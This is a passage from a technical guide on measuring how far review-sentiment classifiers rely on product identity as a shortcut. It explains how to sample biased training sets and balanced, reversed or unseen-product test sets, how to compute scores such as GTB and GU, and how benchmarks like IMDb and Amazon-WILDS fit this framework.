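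Yeste and Rosso tested such corrections on 14,569 sentences from news articles and party manifestos, which experts had labelled with the human values they appeal to. Adjusting the counts with error rates from the pooled data inflated some differences up to 3.9-fold, because the real error rates differed between groups. Correcting each group's estimate with labelled documents from that group worked better, finding 86% of the significant differences between languages, compared with 49% for plain counts. About 20 documents per group were enough to improve on plain counts for the clearest differences. Their texts were not reviews, but error rates affect counts of reviews in the same way, so comparing products requires some labelled texts about each one.

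### A checklist

1. Decide what the output should mean. If it should state the opinion in each text, treat the product's popularity as a nuisance and measure it, even if the link with the label is stable.
2. If the output is a guess at a rating, check whether the classifier will meet the same products with similar shares of positive reviews. If so, use it.
3. If the products or their reputations may change, or if nobody knows, report both: accuracy with the link intact and accuracy with the link broken.
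4. Look for filters in the dataset, such as a minimum number of reviews. If the classifier will also meet what the filter removed, measure it.
5. If words change their meaning between products, use the category as context, balance the labels within each product, and measure what dependence on the individual product remains.
6. If the results will serve to compare products, measure it separately for each one, with labelled texts about that product.
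7. If the same classifier will serve several purposes, report both.

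## Building a biased training set and a balanced test set

Comparing accuracy with and without the link between product and label requires datasets that differ only in that link. Review sites do not supply such datasets, so researchers build them by selecting which reviews to keep, without changing any text or label.

### What changes and what stays the same

The joint distribution of text X, label Y and product S has three factors:

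P(X, Y, S) = P(S) × P(Y | S) × P(X | Y, S)

P(S) is each product's share of the reviews. P(Y | S) gives the shares of positive and negative reviews for each product, and P(X | Y, S) describes how people word a good or a bad review of it. In the definition that Bouvier and colleagues give of generalisation under target bias, only P(Y | S) differs between training and test:

- P_train(Y | S) ≠ P_test(Y | S)
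- P_train(S) = P_test(S)
- P_train(X | Y, S) = P_test(X | Y, S)

Random sampling is enough to meet the condition on wording. If the analyst picks at random from a camera's positive reviews, the chosen reviews differ from the rest only by chance.

*Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021) describes a family of distributions that differ only in the relationship between nuisance and label. A rule that is optimal for one distribution can do worse on another than a guess that ignores the text. According to *Change is Hard* (2023), real datasets often combine a change in this relationship with other problems, such as rare labels, rare nuisance values, or nuisance values that never occurred in training. If several of these change at once, nobody can tell which one caused a drop in accuracy.

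The three conditions still allow P(Y), the overall share of positive reviews, to change, so it must be fixed separately. With star ratings, where the opinion produces the text, the best prediction for an ambiguous review depends partly on how common each label is. If the label shares changed, a classifier could lose accuracy without relying on product identity. Grunenwald and colleagues derive this dependence from Bayes' rule and therefore keep the label shares constant in their own tests.

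Bouvier and colleagues express the strength of the bias with a family of distributions P_β. Each product s has one favoured label, and with K possible labels

P_β(Y = y | S = s) = β if y is the favoured label of s, and (1 − β) / (K − 1) for every other label

With two labels, β = 0.9 means that 90% of a product's training reviews have its favoured label and 10% have the other. If the labels were star ratings from one to five, β = 0.6 would leave 10% for each of the other four, and the unbiased value of β would be 0.2 instead of 0.5.

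### The sampling procedure

Bouvier and colleagues set out the construction as Algorithm 1 in their appendix:

1. Split the reviews into a training pool and a held-out test pool.
2. Put the products into groups, with as many products in each group as there are labels. With two labels, the groups are pairs.
3. Count the training reviews in every cell, meaning every combination of product and label. The size of the smallest cell is N.
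4. Within each group, give each product a different favoured label at random.
5. For each product, draw βN reviews with its favoured label and divide the remaining (1 − β)N evenly among the other labels.

The third step makes different values of β comparable. At β = 1.0, all N reviews from a product must have the same label, which is always possible if every cell contains at least N reviews. Each product then contributes exactly N reviews at every β.

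The fourth step keeps the proportion of each label constant. If both products in a pair favoured the positive label at β = 0.9, the training set would be 90% positive and the product would carry no information about the label. Any loss of accuracy on a balanced test set would then come from the change in label frequency.

The printed pseudocode needs one correction to match the formula for P_β, which requires reviews from every label other than the favoured one. The pseudocode removes each favoured label from a list once a product has taken it, then draws that product's minority reviews only from labels still on the list. With two labels, the list is empty after the second product takes its label, so that product gets no minority reviews and has a bias of 100%.

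### A worked example

Suppose that, after the split, the training pool holds 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews of product A, and 800 of each for product B. The smallest cell has 800 reviews, so N = 800. The random draw assigns positive as the favoured label for A and negative for B. At β = 0.9, A contributes 0.9 × 800 = 720 positive and 80 negative reviews, and B contributes 80 positive and 720 negative.

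The table below shows the same calculation for other values of β. It also gives the mutual information between product and label. For two equally common labels, this is 1 − H(β) bits, where H(β) = −β log₂ β − (1 − β) log₂ (1 − β). The last column gives the unsmoothed naive Bayes weight, ln [β / (1 − β)], of a word that, like "Skywalker", appears only in A's reviews.

| β | A: positive / negative | B: positive / negative | Positive, of all reviews | Information in bits | Weight of a word found only in A's reviews |
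|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 400 / 400 | 400 / 400 | 800 of 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 480 / 320 | 320 / 480 | 800 of 1,600 | 0.03 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 560 / 240 | 240 / 560 | 800 of 1,600 | 0.12 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 640 / 160 | 160 / 640 | 800 of 1,600 | 0.28 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 720 / 80 | 80 / 720 | 800 of 1,600 | 0.53 | 2.2 |
| 1.0 | 800 / 0 | 0 / 800 | 800 of 1,600 | 1 | unlimited |

The training set has the same size and label balance in every row, so neither can explain a difference in results between two values of β.

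The information grows faster as β increases. Going from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.03 bits, while going from 0.9 to 1.0 adds 0.47. A study that tests only mild biases may therefore find little effect and miss a serious one at stronger biases. In the earlier Star Wars example, "dull" had a weight of −1.1, and a product name outweighs it once β passes 0.75. Results at β = 1.0 are best read as a limiting case, because the training data then contain no conflicting reviews and so no evidence that a product's name and the reviewer's opinion are separate.

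Keeping the training sets comparable across values of β leaves some reviews unused. The example uses 1,600 of the 3,600 reviews in the training pool. An analyst interested only in β = 0.5 could have used all of them, but if every setting used as many reviews as it could, the training set would shrink as β rose, and a smaller training set lowers accuracy by itself. Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, avoided this by fixing the sizes in advance. They classified hospital notes from two sources by whether they mentioned drug abuse, with 2,000 notes for training and 500 for testing in every setting, and never drew a note twice.

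### Two test sets

Testing requires two held-out sets, a balanced one in which label and product are independent and a biased one with the same β as the training data. The GTB score is the ratio of the classifier's accuracies on these sets. Accuracy on the training reviews would be a poor substitute for accuracy on the biased test set, because a classifier usually does better on reviews it has already seen. The two test sets contain only reviews that are new to the classifier, and differ only in the link between product and label.

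Algorithm 1 returns the held-out pool unchanged, and the analyst has to build the biased test set separately. In the example, if a fifth of the original reviews were held out, the pool contains 250 positive and 250 negative reviews of A, and 200 of each for B. Label and product are independent in this pool, but A supplies 56% of it and only 50% of the training set, which violates the condition on P(S). Drawing the same number of reviews from each of the four combinations of label and product fixes this. It also fixes a more serious imbalance, which occurs when some products have mostly positive reviews in the original collection and therefore in the held-out pool.

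These three test sets of 400 reviews each fit into the held-out pool:

| Test set | A: positive / negative | B: positive / negative | Accuracy from guessing each product's favoured label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased like the training set | 180 / 20 | 20 / 180 | 90% |
| Balanced | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 50% |
| Reversed | 20 / 180 | 180 / 20 | 10% |

The biased test must use the same pairing of products and labels as the training set. If the analyst draws a new pairing for the test, A may have mostly negative reviews. With only two products, that would turn the biased test into the reversed one. With many products, some would keep their favoured label and others would switch, so the result would fall between those of the biased and reversed tests.

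The biased test contains only 40 conflicting reviews, so chance has a large influence on how many of them the classifier gets right. A more economical method is to run the classifier once on the whole held-out pool and record its accuracy in each cell. Let a be the average accuracy on agreeing reviews and c the average on conflicting ones. Since sampling changes only the mixture, the expected accuracy on a test set with bias b is

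b × a + (1 − b) × c

For the actors' names that Grunenwald and colleagues inserted, a was 87.0% and c was 57.4%. If every test review contained one of these names, accuracy would be 84.0% at a test bias of 0.9, 72.2% on a balanced test set and 60.4% at a reversed bias of 0.1.

### Redrawing the pairs

The outcome depends on which label happens to be favoured for each product. Positive reviews of a war film may contain words such as "brutal" and "harrowing", which tend to appear in negative reviews elsewhere. The training set reinforces this association if the film's favoured label is negative and counteracts it if the label is positive.

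Grunenwald and colleagues found such an asymmetry between their two actors. Naming the "positive" actor in negative reviews lowered accuracy on those reviews by 22.1 points, while naming the "negative" actor in positive reviews lowered accuracy on those by 15.1. They suspect that the pretrained language model already associated the two names with sentiment to different degrees. They did not repeat the experiment with the names swapped, so their figures cannot separate the effect of the names from the effect of the labels.

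Two products allow only two assignments, so an analyst can run both. Fifty products in 25 fixed pairs allow 2²⁵ assignments, about 34 million, so the analyst has to run a handful chosen at random.

Five repetitions are common in this literature, though they give only a rough idea of the spread. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, a software library for tests of this kind, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) trained a standard classifier to predict from hospital notes whether a patient had died. They reversed the link between the notes' source and the outcome, then measured accuracy on the group of notes the classifier predicted worst. The mean over five random seeds was 37%, with a standard deviation of six points. The standard error of that mean is 6 / √5, or nearly three points, so a two-point difference between classifiers would be weak evidence that one was better. Using the same pairings for every classifier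 and every β removes some noise from the comparison.

### Varying training bias and test bias independently

The balanced and biased tests are two points in a larger design that predates the study by Bouvier and colleagues. In *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias* (2016), Landeiro and Culotta gave the training and test sets separate bias parameters. Each parameter is the share of positive labels for one value of the nuisance and runs from 0.1 to 0.9, while P(Y) and P(S) stay the same in both sets. When the parameter is below 0.5, that nuisance value favours the negative label, so the grid includes cases where the association reverses between training and test, in either direction.

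*Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift* (Landeiro and Culotta, 2018) illustrates the sampling with 100 Twitter users, half of them men and half women, split evenly between New York and Los Angeles. In the example, 30% of the men in the training set should live in New York, compared with 90% of the men in the test set. Leaving out some users produces these proportions without changing anyone's gender or city, but a stronger bias requires leaving out more users. If each combination of gender and city has 25 users, the largest possible sample is about 71 users when 30% of the men are New Yorkers and 55 when 90% are.

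They measure the distance between training and test by the difference between two correlations. When both labels and both nuisance values are equally common, the correlation at bias b is 2b − 1, and the difference is

δ = 2 × (training bias − test bias)

Nine of the combinations look like this:

| Training bias | Test bias 0.1 | Test bias 0.5 | Test bias 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | same bias, δ = 0 | balanced test, δ = −0.8 | reversed, δ = −1.6 |
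| 0.5 | biased test only, δ = 0.8 | no bias in either, δ = 0 | biased test only, δ = −0.8 |
| 0.9 | reversed, δ = 1.6 | balanced test, δ = 0.8 | same bias, δ = 0 |

Bouvier and colleagues compare the balanced cell with the same-bias cell in the same row. The row for an unbiased training set is a useful control. A classifier trained on data with no link between product and sentiment should score about the same on all three tests. If it does not, some cells are harder than others for reasons unrelated to the shortcut.

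Landeiro and Culotta summarise the grid by plotting accuracy against δ and, after averaging over all training biases, against the test bias. The averaged plot can completely hide a classifier's reliance on a shortcut. On a test set with a bias of 0.9, a classifier that only guesses each product's favoured label scores 10%, 50% or 90%, depending on its training data, and averages 50%. It also averages 50% at every other test bias, so its line is flat and the classifier looks robust.

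Some combinations are impossible. If a share q of all reviews concerns product A, a share p of all reviews is positive, and A's own reviews are positive with probability b, the reviews of the other product must be positive with probability

(p − q × b) / (1 − q)

This has to lie between 0 and 1, so if A supplies 75% of the reviews and half of all reviews are positive, b cannot exceed 0.5 / 0.75, or 67%. Landeiro and Culotta used the horror genre as the nuisance in film reviews. Only about 18% of the films were horror, and δ ranged from −0.7 to 0.7 instead of −1.6 to 1.6. Ding and colleagues also varied the share of notes from each source and discarded the combinations they could not sample, which left 1,287 settings.

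In a complete grid of training and test biases, each new training bias requires a new classifier, while each new test bias requires only another mixture of the same held-out texts. Tan and colleagues therefore fix the training bias and vary the test bias. They measure bias as the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the positive shares in the two sources. They train at −0.6, which corresponds to β = 0.8, and test from −1 (a bias of 0.91 in the training direction) to 1 (0.91 in the opposite direction).

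On three datasets, the position on this scale explained 86%, 94% and 97% of the variation in worst-group accuracy. Some of this relationship follows arithmetically, because the test sets differ only in their mixture of texts. More importantly, across five repetitions with different seeds, accuracy on a test with the training bias poorly predicted accuracy on the reversed test. Choosing the classifier with the best ordinary test score would not have selected the one least dependent on the source.

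### Balanced or reversed

A balanced test gives the accuracy to expect if a product's reputation stopped predicting the label. The shortcut helps on the half of the reviews that agree with the training bias, which partly offsets the damage on the other half. In the experiment with actors' names, accuracy pooled over unaltered, agreeing and conflicting reviews was only 1.6 points lower than on data like the training set, even though accuracy on agreeing and conflicting reviews differed by almost 30 points. A balanced test is therefore more informative when accuracy is reported separately for each half.

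A balanced test also cannot show that a shortcut has pushed a classifier's accuracy below chance, because a classifier that relies only on the product scores exactly 50% there. A test that reverses the training association can. In another experiment, Grunenwald and colleagues trained classifiers to tell two professions apart from short biographies, in data where gender strongly predicted the profession, and tested them on biographies where the association was reversed. They had also mislabelled a quarter of the training examples, which made gender a more attractive cue. Accuracy averaged 43% over ten pairs of professions, ranging from 8% for attorneys and paralegals to 77% for rappers and paralegals. The same reversal can therefore do severe damage or fairly little, depending on how easily the text separates the labels without the shortcut.

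Reversals do happen in real data. Landeiro and Culotta study speeches in the Canadian Parliament, where the task is to recognise the speaker's party and the nuisance is whether that party is in government. The Liberals governed during the 36th Parliament and the Conservatives during the 39th, so the correlation between being Liberal and being in government went from 1 to −1. A product's reviews could reverse in the same way if, for example, the maker of a popular kettle switched to a cheaper seal. Some uses also depend almost entirely on conflicting reviews, even if no reputation changes. A company searching for complaints about a well-reviewed bestseller needs the classifier to recognise negative reviews of that product, and accuracy on a balanced test set would overstate how well it does so.

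Full reversal is too severe a test of gradual change. Landeiro and Culotta also examined tweets by members of the US Congress, with party as the label and healthcare as the nuisance topic. Between training periods in late 2013 and test periods up to August 2016, δ stayed between about −0.1 and 0.4. With equally common labels and products, a δ of 0.4 corresponds to a move from a bias of 0.9 to 0.7, which is still short of balance. This is one political dataset, and product reputations may change faster or slower.

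A reversed test also rewards overcorrection. Grunenwald and colleagues tried a training method that penalises reliance on unstable cues. At the strongest setting, accuracy on positive reviews rose by 5.1 points when the text named the "negative" actor. The classifier had overcorrected and begun to treat that name as a sign of praise. A reversed test counts this as an improvement, while a balanced test shows both the gain on conflicting reviews and the loss on agreeing ones.

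The balanced test is therefore the better default, but the reversed test is fairer when a sudden change in reputation is likely or when the conflicting reviews are the ones that matter. Both use the same held-out pool and trained classifier, so there is little reason to omit either. Tan and colleagues trained with the bias in only one direction, but they advise simulating shifts in both directions because the pattern of losses can depend on the direction.

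### Errors that spoil the comparison

The most damaging mistake is to draw the biased sample first and then split it into training and test sets. The test set then has the same bias as the training set and hides the shortcut, just as an ordinary random split does. Building a balanced test set from the leftover reviews does not solve the problem. In the worked example at β = 0.9, the leftovers are 280 positive and 920 negative reviews of A, and 720 positive and 80 negative reviews of B. A balanced test set could use only 80 from each cell, and at β = 1.0 it would be impossible because no negative reviews of B would remain. The test set would also change with β, so results for different biases would not be comparable.

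Duplicate reviews cause a subtler error. The same text may appear twice because a reviewer posted it again, or because a shop shows it under several colours of one product. If one copy is in the training set and another is in the test set, a classifier that memorises texts will label the second copy correctly regardless of what it has learned about opinions. Suppose its accuracy on new conflicting reviews is 57%, but a fifth of the conflicting test reviews are copies that it has memorised. The measured accuracy will be about 66%, so the shortcut will look weaker than it is. Removing duplicates before the split prevents this. Tan and colleagues go further and keep all texts from the same subject, such as a patient, on one side of the split. For reviews, the subject would be the reviewer.

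A product with too few reviews of one label limits how many reviews can be used from every product. One with 1,500 positive and 30 negative reviews sets N to 30, and at β = 0.9 it contributes 27 reviews with its favoured label and three with the other. Calculating N separately for each pair of products, and pairing products of similar size, reduces this loss. Copying the scarce reviews only creates duplicates. Most analysts will have to set a minimum and drop the products below it, which selects for products that divide opinion, so the results may not carry over to products that nearly everybody likes. Tan and colleagues count this scarcity among the field's open problems, because most nuisance variables with many values have a long tail of rare ones.

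The overall label frequency can shift unnoticed. If the analyst ignores N and takes as many reviews as β = 0.9 allows, A supplies 1,000 positive and 111 negative reviews and B supplies 89 and 800. The training set is then 54% positive instead of 50%, and A accounts for 56% of it. An odd number of products can cause a larger imbalance. With three products of equal size, two of which have mostly positive reviews, the training set is 63% positive, and part of any drop in performance on the balanced test will come from the classifier's general tendency to predict that label. Counting the labels in every training and test set after sampling takes a minute and reveals the imbalance.

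Wrong product IDs weaken the bias, but this doesn't show in the counts. If one in ten reviews in the worked example is really about the other product, a nominal bias of 0.9 is actually 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the information that the product carries about the label falls from 0.53 to 0.32 bits. In data that hasn't been resampled, such errors make the link between product and label look weaker than it is. *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints* (Landeiro and Culotta, 2017) gives the example of an observed correlation of 0.5 where the true one is 0.8. Reading a few dozen reviews per product will show whether the IDs can be trusted.

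## Testing on products absent from training

A balanced test set contains only products that appear in the training data. A shop that adds new items every week also needs to know how well the classifier handles reviews of them. Generalisation onto unknown (GU) measures this as accuracy on products absent from training, expressed as a percentage of accuracy on products that were present.

### The procedure

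Bouvier and colleagues divide the products into two sets with no product in common, S′ for training and S* for testing. Every product in a set has the same weight, and label and product are independent in both sets:

- P_train(S) = 1 / |S′| for products in S′, and 0 for all others
- P_test(S) = 1 / |S*| for products in S*, and 0 for all others
- P_train(Y | S) = P_test(Y | S) = P(Y)

Here |S′| is the number of products in S′. The last condition keeps this test separate from the one for target bias. Without it, accuracy on new products could fall because a shortcut had stopped working, because the wording was unfamiliar, or both, and a single number would combine the two losses.

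In practice the procedure has five steps:

1. Draw equally many positive and negative reviews for every product.
2. Divide the products at random into two halves.
3. Set aside some reviews of each product in the first half and train on the rest.
4. Measure accuracy on the reviews set aside (seen products) and on reviews from the second half (unseen products).
5. Divide the accuracy on unseen products by the accuracy on seen ones, then repeat from step 2 with a new division.

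Bouvier and colleagues randomly divided the same 50 products into two halves of 25, and did this 50 times. The divisions are not independent, because two test halves share 12.5 products on average. Dividing the standard deviation by √50 would therefore understate the uncertainty for products outside the sample.

With balanced training data, any drop in accuracy on unseen products comes mainly from opinions in product-specific wording, such as "fogs up" for a lens. Suppose 80% of reviews contain general opinion words, and the classifier labels 95% of these correctly for any product. The other 20% contain only product-specific opinions, and the classifier labels 90% of these correctly for seen products and 50% for unseen ones. Its accuracy is then 94% on seen products and 86% on unseen ones, a GU of 91%. If only 5% of reviews contained only product-specific opinions, GU would be 98%.

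### Why the score needs a matched test

Low accuracy on unseen products can mean that the classifier generalises poorly to them, or that their reviews are hard to classify. In *WILDS*, a collection of benchmarks in which the test data differ from the training data, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) trained BERT to predict ratings of one to five stars from Amazon reviews of books, films and television, home and kitchen goods, and electronics. Accuracy was 75.4% on new reviews from those four categories. On categories absent from training, it ranged from 69.4% for luxury beauty products to 91.2% for gift cards, whose reviews must be easier to classify.

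The classifier was 75.2% accurate on clothing, shoes and jewellery, a category absent from its training data. This was 99.7% of the 75.4% baseline, but only 91% of the 83.0% reached by a classifier trained on reviews from that category. The loss was two points for pet supplies and small or absent for most other categories. However, some of the comparison classifiers had much smaller training sets, which could hide a loss.

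Koh and colleagues therefore recommend measuring both accuracies on the same test reviews. The ideal reference is a second classifier trained on the same number of reviews as the first, all of them other reviews of the test products. If there are too few of these, the analyst can use those available to replace part of the original training set, keeping the set the same size.

The reference that Bouvier and colleagues use comes from the training products instead. This is reasonable when the division is random and the analyst repeats it often, since neither half is then harder on average. A single division can still mislead. In this invented example, the reviews in half B are harder than those in half A:

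| Trained on | Accuracy on half A | Accuracy on half B | Unseen as a percentage of seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half A | 90% | 78% | 87% |
| Half B | 88% | 80% | 110% |

Comparing scores within each column removes the effect of the difference in difficulty. On each half, the classifier trained on the other half scores two points lower than the one trained on that half, and the combined score is (78 + 88) / (90 + 80), or 98%. Swapping the halves requires one more training run per division. A score well above 100% suggests that the halves differ in difficulty.

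### Unseen films in the IMDb dataset

The best-known sentiment dataset, from *Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis* (Maas, Daly and colleagues, 2011), tests classifiers on unseen products, because no film appears in both its training half and its test half. It contains 50,000 film reviews from IMDb, with at most 30 per film and equally many positive and negative reviews in each half. Reviews scoring 4 out of 10 or lower count as negative and those scoring 7 or higher as positive, and the dataset leaves out the ones in between.

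Maas and colleagues chose this design because of a flaw they had found in an older benchmark, the 2,000 film reviews that Pang and Lee released in 2004. Of these, 1,299 shared their film with at least one other review. For 249 of the 406 films with more than one review, or 61%, all the reviews had the same label. If labels were random, with positive and negative equally likely, the expected share would be at most 50%, the chance that two reviews agree. In the standard random splits, about half of the test reviews shared both film and label with a training review. They concluded that a classifier could do well by memorising character names and plot terms.

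According to the dataset's documentation, *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*, the cap of 30 reviews per film exists because reviews of the same film tend to have correlated ratings. With this cap, the training half contains at least 834 films, and no film supplies more than 0.12% of the reviews.

The documentation adds that memorising terms unique to a film brings no significant gain on the test set. This is right for terms that are unique, but films share actors, directors and recurring characters, so a weight on "Spielberg" or "Skywalker" can carry over to a film outside the training set.

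IMDb also lacks a matched test on films seen in training, so it provides only half of a GU score. Results on the older benchmark cannot replace that test. A word-count classifier scored 85.5% on the older benchmark and 87.8% on IMDb, even though the IMDb test films were new to it. The IMDb training set was about 14 times as large, which probably outweighed any loss from unfamiliar films.

### Unseen reviewers in Amazon-WILDS

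Amazon-WILDS, a benchmark in the collection by Koh and colleagues, holds out reviewers instead of products. It contains 539,502 reviews rated from one to five stars. The training set has 245,502 reviews by 1,252 people. Of the four evaluation sets, two use reviewers from the training set and two use other reviewers. Each reviewer in an evaluation set contributes exactly 75 reviews.

The main measure is accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, because a classifier with good average accuracy can still fail for many individuals. These are the results for DistilBERT with standard training:

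| Evaluation set | Reviewers | Reviews | Average accuracy | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen reviewers, validation | 626 | 46,950 | 75.7% | 58.7% |
| Seen reviewers, test | 626 | 46,950 | 74.7% | 57.3% |
| Unseen reviewers, validation | 1,334 | 100,050 | 72.7% | 55.2% |
| Unseen reviewers, test | 1,334 | 100,050 | 71.9% | 53.8% |

On the test sets, average accuracy was 2.8 points lower for unseen reviewers than for seen reviewers, and accuracy at the 10th percentile was 3.5 points lower. The classifier kept 96% of its average accuracy on unseen reviewers. The two groups of seen reviewers differed by a point even though they were assigned at random, so the drop is probably real, but its size is uncertain by about a point.

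Accuracy varies between reviewers by much more than it drops when reviewers are new to the model. For individual unseen reviewers, it ranged from 12% to 100%. With 75 reviews each, some of this variation is due to chance, but if every reviewer were equally easy to classify, the 10th percentile would be 65.4% rather than the observed 53.8%. Koh and colleagues note that some people's reviews may reveal little about their rating.

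A follow-up experiment supports that explanation. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) added 268,761 more reviews by the test reviewers to the training data. With the star ratings included, average accuracy rose from 72.0% to 73.6%, and the 10th percentile rose from 54.2% to 56.4%. Even a classifier trained on a reviewer's other ratings did poorly on the hardest tenth of reviewers, and part of the gain may come from having twice as much data. Without the ratings, the added reviews did not help, and the four methods tested reached between 52.3% and 53.9% at the 10th percentile.

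Newer models have hardly changed these figures. In October 2025, Zhu and colleagues trained a more recent text model that accepts longer inputs. Given only the review, it scored 0.2 points higher than DistilBERT on average and 0.9 points higher at the 10th percentile. Another of their models, a small network on top of a BERT model already trained for sentiment, had a higher average (73.0%) but a lower 10th percentile (53.3%). The 1.3-point gain at the 10th percentile from adding the reviewer's other reviews, described earlier, equals one more correct review out of 75 for the reviewer at that rank.

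*Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) tests on unseen reviewers, but lets the classifier return several possible star ratings and measures how often the true one is among them. Two methods designed for new domains increased that share, which is not comparable with ordinary accuracy. The experiment also excluded every combination of reviewer and rating with fewer than 100 reviews, leaving only very prolific reviewers.

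Amazon-WILDS has a milder version of the same limitation, since it includes only people with at least 150 reviews. More importantly, the new reviewers in its test set may well be writing about products from the training set, so its results cannot replace a test on unseen products.

### How a good result can hide a shortcut

A classifier can do very well on unseen products and still do badly under target bias. In the 2019 study, fastText kept more than 98% of its accuracy on new products before any filtering, but it was vulnerable to biased training data.

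One reason is that the GU procedure trains on balanced data. Each product's name then appears about equally often in positive and negative reviews, so the classifier gives it little weight. The procedure therefore never produces the shortcut that a target-bias test is meant to detect.

The other reason applies even when the training data are biased. A word that never occurred in training has no learned weight, so the name of a new product cannot affect the prediction. In the earlier Star Wars example, the biased classifier correctly labelled only five of the 20 reviews in the balanced test that contained both "Skywalker" and "dull". Suppose 20 reviews of an unseen film contain "dull", and again five are positive and 15 negative. The classifier labels all of them negative and gets 15 right, because none contains "Skywalker". Its weight on that word is unchanged and would still cause the same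 errors on reviews that contain it.

This reasoning applies most strictly to classifiers that learn all their weights from the training reviews. A pretrained language model may already associate a new product's name with praise or criticism, as Grunenwald and colleagues suspected for their two actors.

### Training bias and product novelty combined

Training data can be biased or unbiased, and test products can be seen or unseen. The accuracies in this table are invented, and all tests are balanced unless marked otherwise.

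| Training data | Seen products | Unseen products |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased (β = 0.5) | 90%, the reference for GU | 88%, which gives a GU of 98% |
| Biased (β = 0.9) | 76%, or 94% on a test with the training bias, which gives a GTB of 81% | 85%, covered by neither score |

Neither definition covers biased training followed by testing on unseen products, because GU requires unbiased training and generalisation under target bias (GTB) requires the same products in training and test. Yet this situation is common, as when a company trains on whatever reviews it has, including those of popular products, and then launches a new product.

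The most informative comparison for this case is with the figure above it. Both classifiers are tested on the same reviews of unseen products, so differences in difficulty cancel out, provided that the training sets are the same size and cover the same products. In the table, biased training lowers the score by three points on unseen products and by 14 on seen ones. Since the names of the unseen products have no weight in the classifier, most of the 14-point drop must come from product names, and the three-point drop has some other cause.

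One possible cause is that the classifier learned less about opinions. In fastText, the adjustments to all weights shrink as predictions improve. If product names already predict most labels, "dull" receives smaller adjustments than it would in balanced data. Naive Bayes does not have this problem because it calculates each word's weight separately. In the Star Wars data, it gave "dull" the same weight whether the data was biased or balanced.

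The other possible cause is that the classifier uses words shared by several products as a shortcut. A classifier trained on reviews of one brand's well-liked cameras may give the brand name a positive weight, then apply that weight to reviews of the brand's disappointing new camera. The analyst can tell the causes apart by holding out whole brands. If the loss shrinks, shared brand names probably caused part of it.

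IMDb belongs in this fourth category. Its labels are balanced overall but not within each film, and its test films are absent from the training set. A classifier may therefore have learned which training films people like without lowering its test score, so a high IMDb score is no evidence that it would correctly label a negative review of a well-liked film from the training set.

Amazon-WILDS has a similar mixture of effects, with reviewers in place of products. It does not balance the ratings within each reviewer, so a classifier may learn to recognise a generous reviewer's style and predict five stars. This helps on seen reviewers but not on most new ones. The 2.8-point gap between seen and new reviewers can therefore include both the loss of this advantage and any difficulty with unfamiliar wording.

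### Products, brands or categories

The test should hold out whatever will be new when the classifier is in use. If a shop regularly receives new models from familiar brands, holding out single products is realistic. If it plans to take on new manufacturers, the test should hold out whole brands, and if it plans to expand from books into kitchen goods, the test should hold out a whole category. Each step reduces the vocabulary that the training and test reviews share, so a good score on held-out products does not guarantee a good score on held-out categories.

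Holding out half the products also makes the training data less varied. Koh and colleagues compared a classifier trained only on books with one trained on four categories, using the same number of reviews. The four-category classifier was 4.2 points more accurate on garden products and 3.3 points more accurate on toys, but no better on the Kindle shop, whose reviews presumably resemble book reviews. A classifier trained on 25 products may likewise do worse on new ones than the final version trained on all 50. Holding out one product at a time avoids most of this difference, but it requires 50 training runs, rather than one for each division of the products.

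### Versions of the same product

Shops often give separate IDs to the black and white versions of a kettle, or to the hardback and paperback of a novel. If one version is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the "unseen" product shares its name, its faults and possibly its reviews with a product the classifier was trained on. Suppose accuracy is 90% on seen products and 80% on truly new ones, and three in ten test products are versions of training products. The measured accuracy will be about 83%, so the drop will appear to be about 7 percentage points instead of 10.

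Grouping the versions before splitting the data solves most of the problem, but exact matching misses some of them. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026) examines this in a different task, sorting purchased items into categories by their description. On one dataset, a fine-tuned DistilBERT scored 87.1% with a random split and 83.0% when identical descriptions were kept on the same side of the split. The grouping did not remove near-duplicates or shared brand names, so 83.0% may still overstate performance on entirely new products.

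Within the random split, accuracy was 92.5% on descriptions that also occurred in training and 78.5% on the others. This 14-point gap may reflect rarity as well as novelty. A common item almost always has a copy in the training set, so the novel descriptions in a random split are mostly rare items, which may be harder anyway. Splitting by product avoids this problem, because common and rare products are equally likely to end up in the test half.

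### Spread across products

An average of 88% can come from 25 products that all score about 88%, or from 22 that score 94% and three that score 44%. The standard deviation across random divisions does not distinguish these cases because each division averages over 25 products. The analyst has to calculate accuracy for each product and report a low percentile or the worst few products alongside the mean, for both seen and unseen products.

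The number of reviews per product limits how much such figures reveal. If a classifier's true accuracy on a product is p, chance alone gives the accuracy measured on n reviews a standard deviation of

√[p(1 − p) / n]

For an accuracy of 72%, this is about five points with 75 reviews and nine points with 25.

In a second test, Koh and colleagues trained BERT on Yelp reviews and tested it on 25 reviews per person. The 10th percentile of per-reviewer accuracy was 56.0% for both seen and unseen reviewers. But with 25 reviews each, accuracy moves in steps of four points, so a smaller difference would not show.

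That 56.0% on Yelp is close to the 53.8% on Amazon, and the averages are similar (71.5% and 71.9%), but chance accounts for more of the spread on Yelp. If the accuracies follow a bell curve, the standard deviation between reviewers after removing chance variation is about eight points on Yelp and 13 on Amazon. The same correction is advisable before concluding that a classifier fails on a particular product, especially one with only a few dozen test reviews.

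## Computing and reading the scores

Most scores for dependence on product identity combine a, the accuracy on agreeing reviews, and c, the accuracy on conflicting ones. The running example is an invented classifier trained at β = 0.9, with a = 0.96 and c = 0.80 for both labels. Every product supplies the same number of reviews, and each label is the majority label for half the products.

### Generalisation under target bias

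Agreeing reviews make up a share β of the biased test and half of the balanced one, so:

- biased-test accuracy = βa + (1 − β)c = 0.9 × 0.96 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.944
- balanced-test accuracy = (a + c) / 2 = 0.88
- GTB = 100% × balanced-test accuracy / biased-test accuracy = 93.2%

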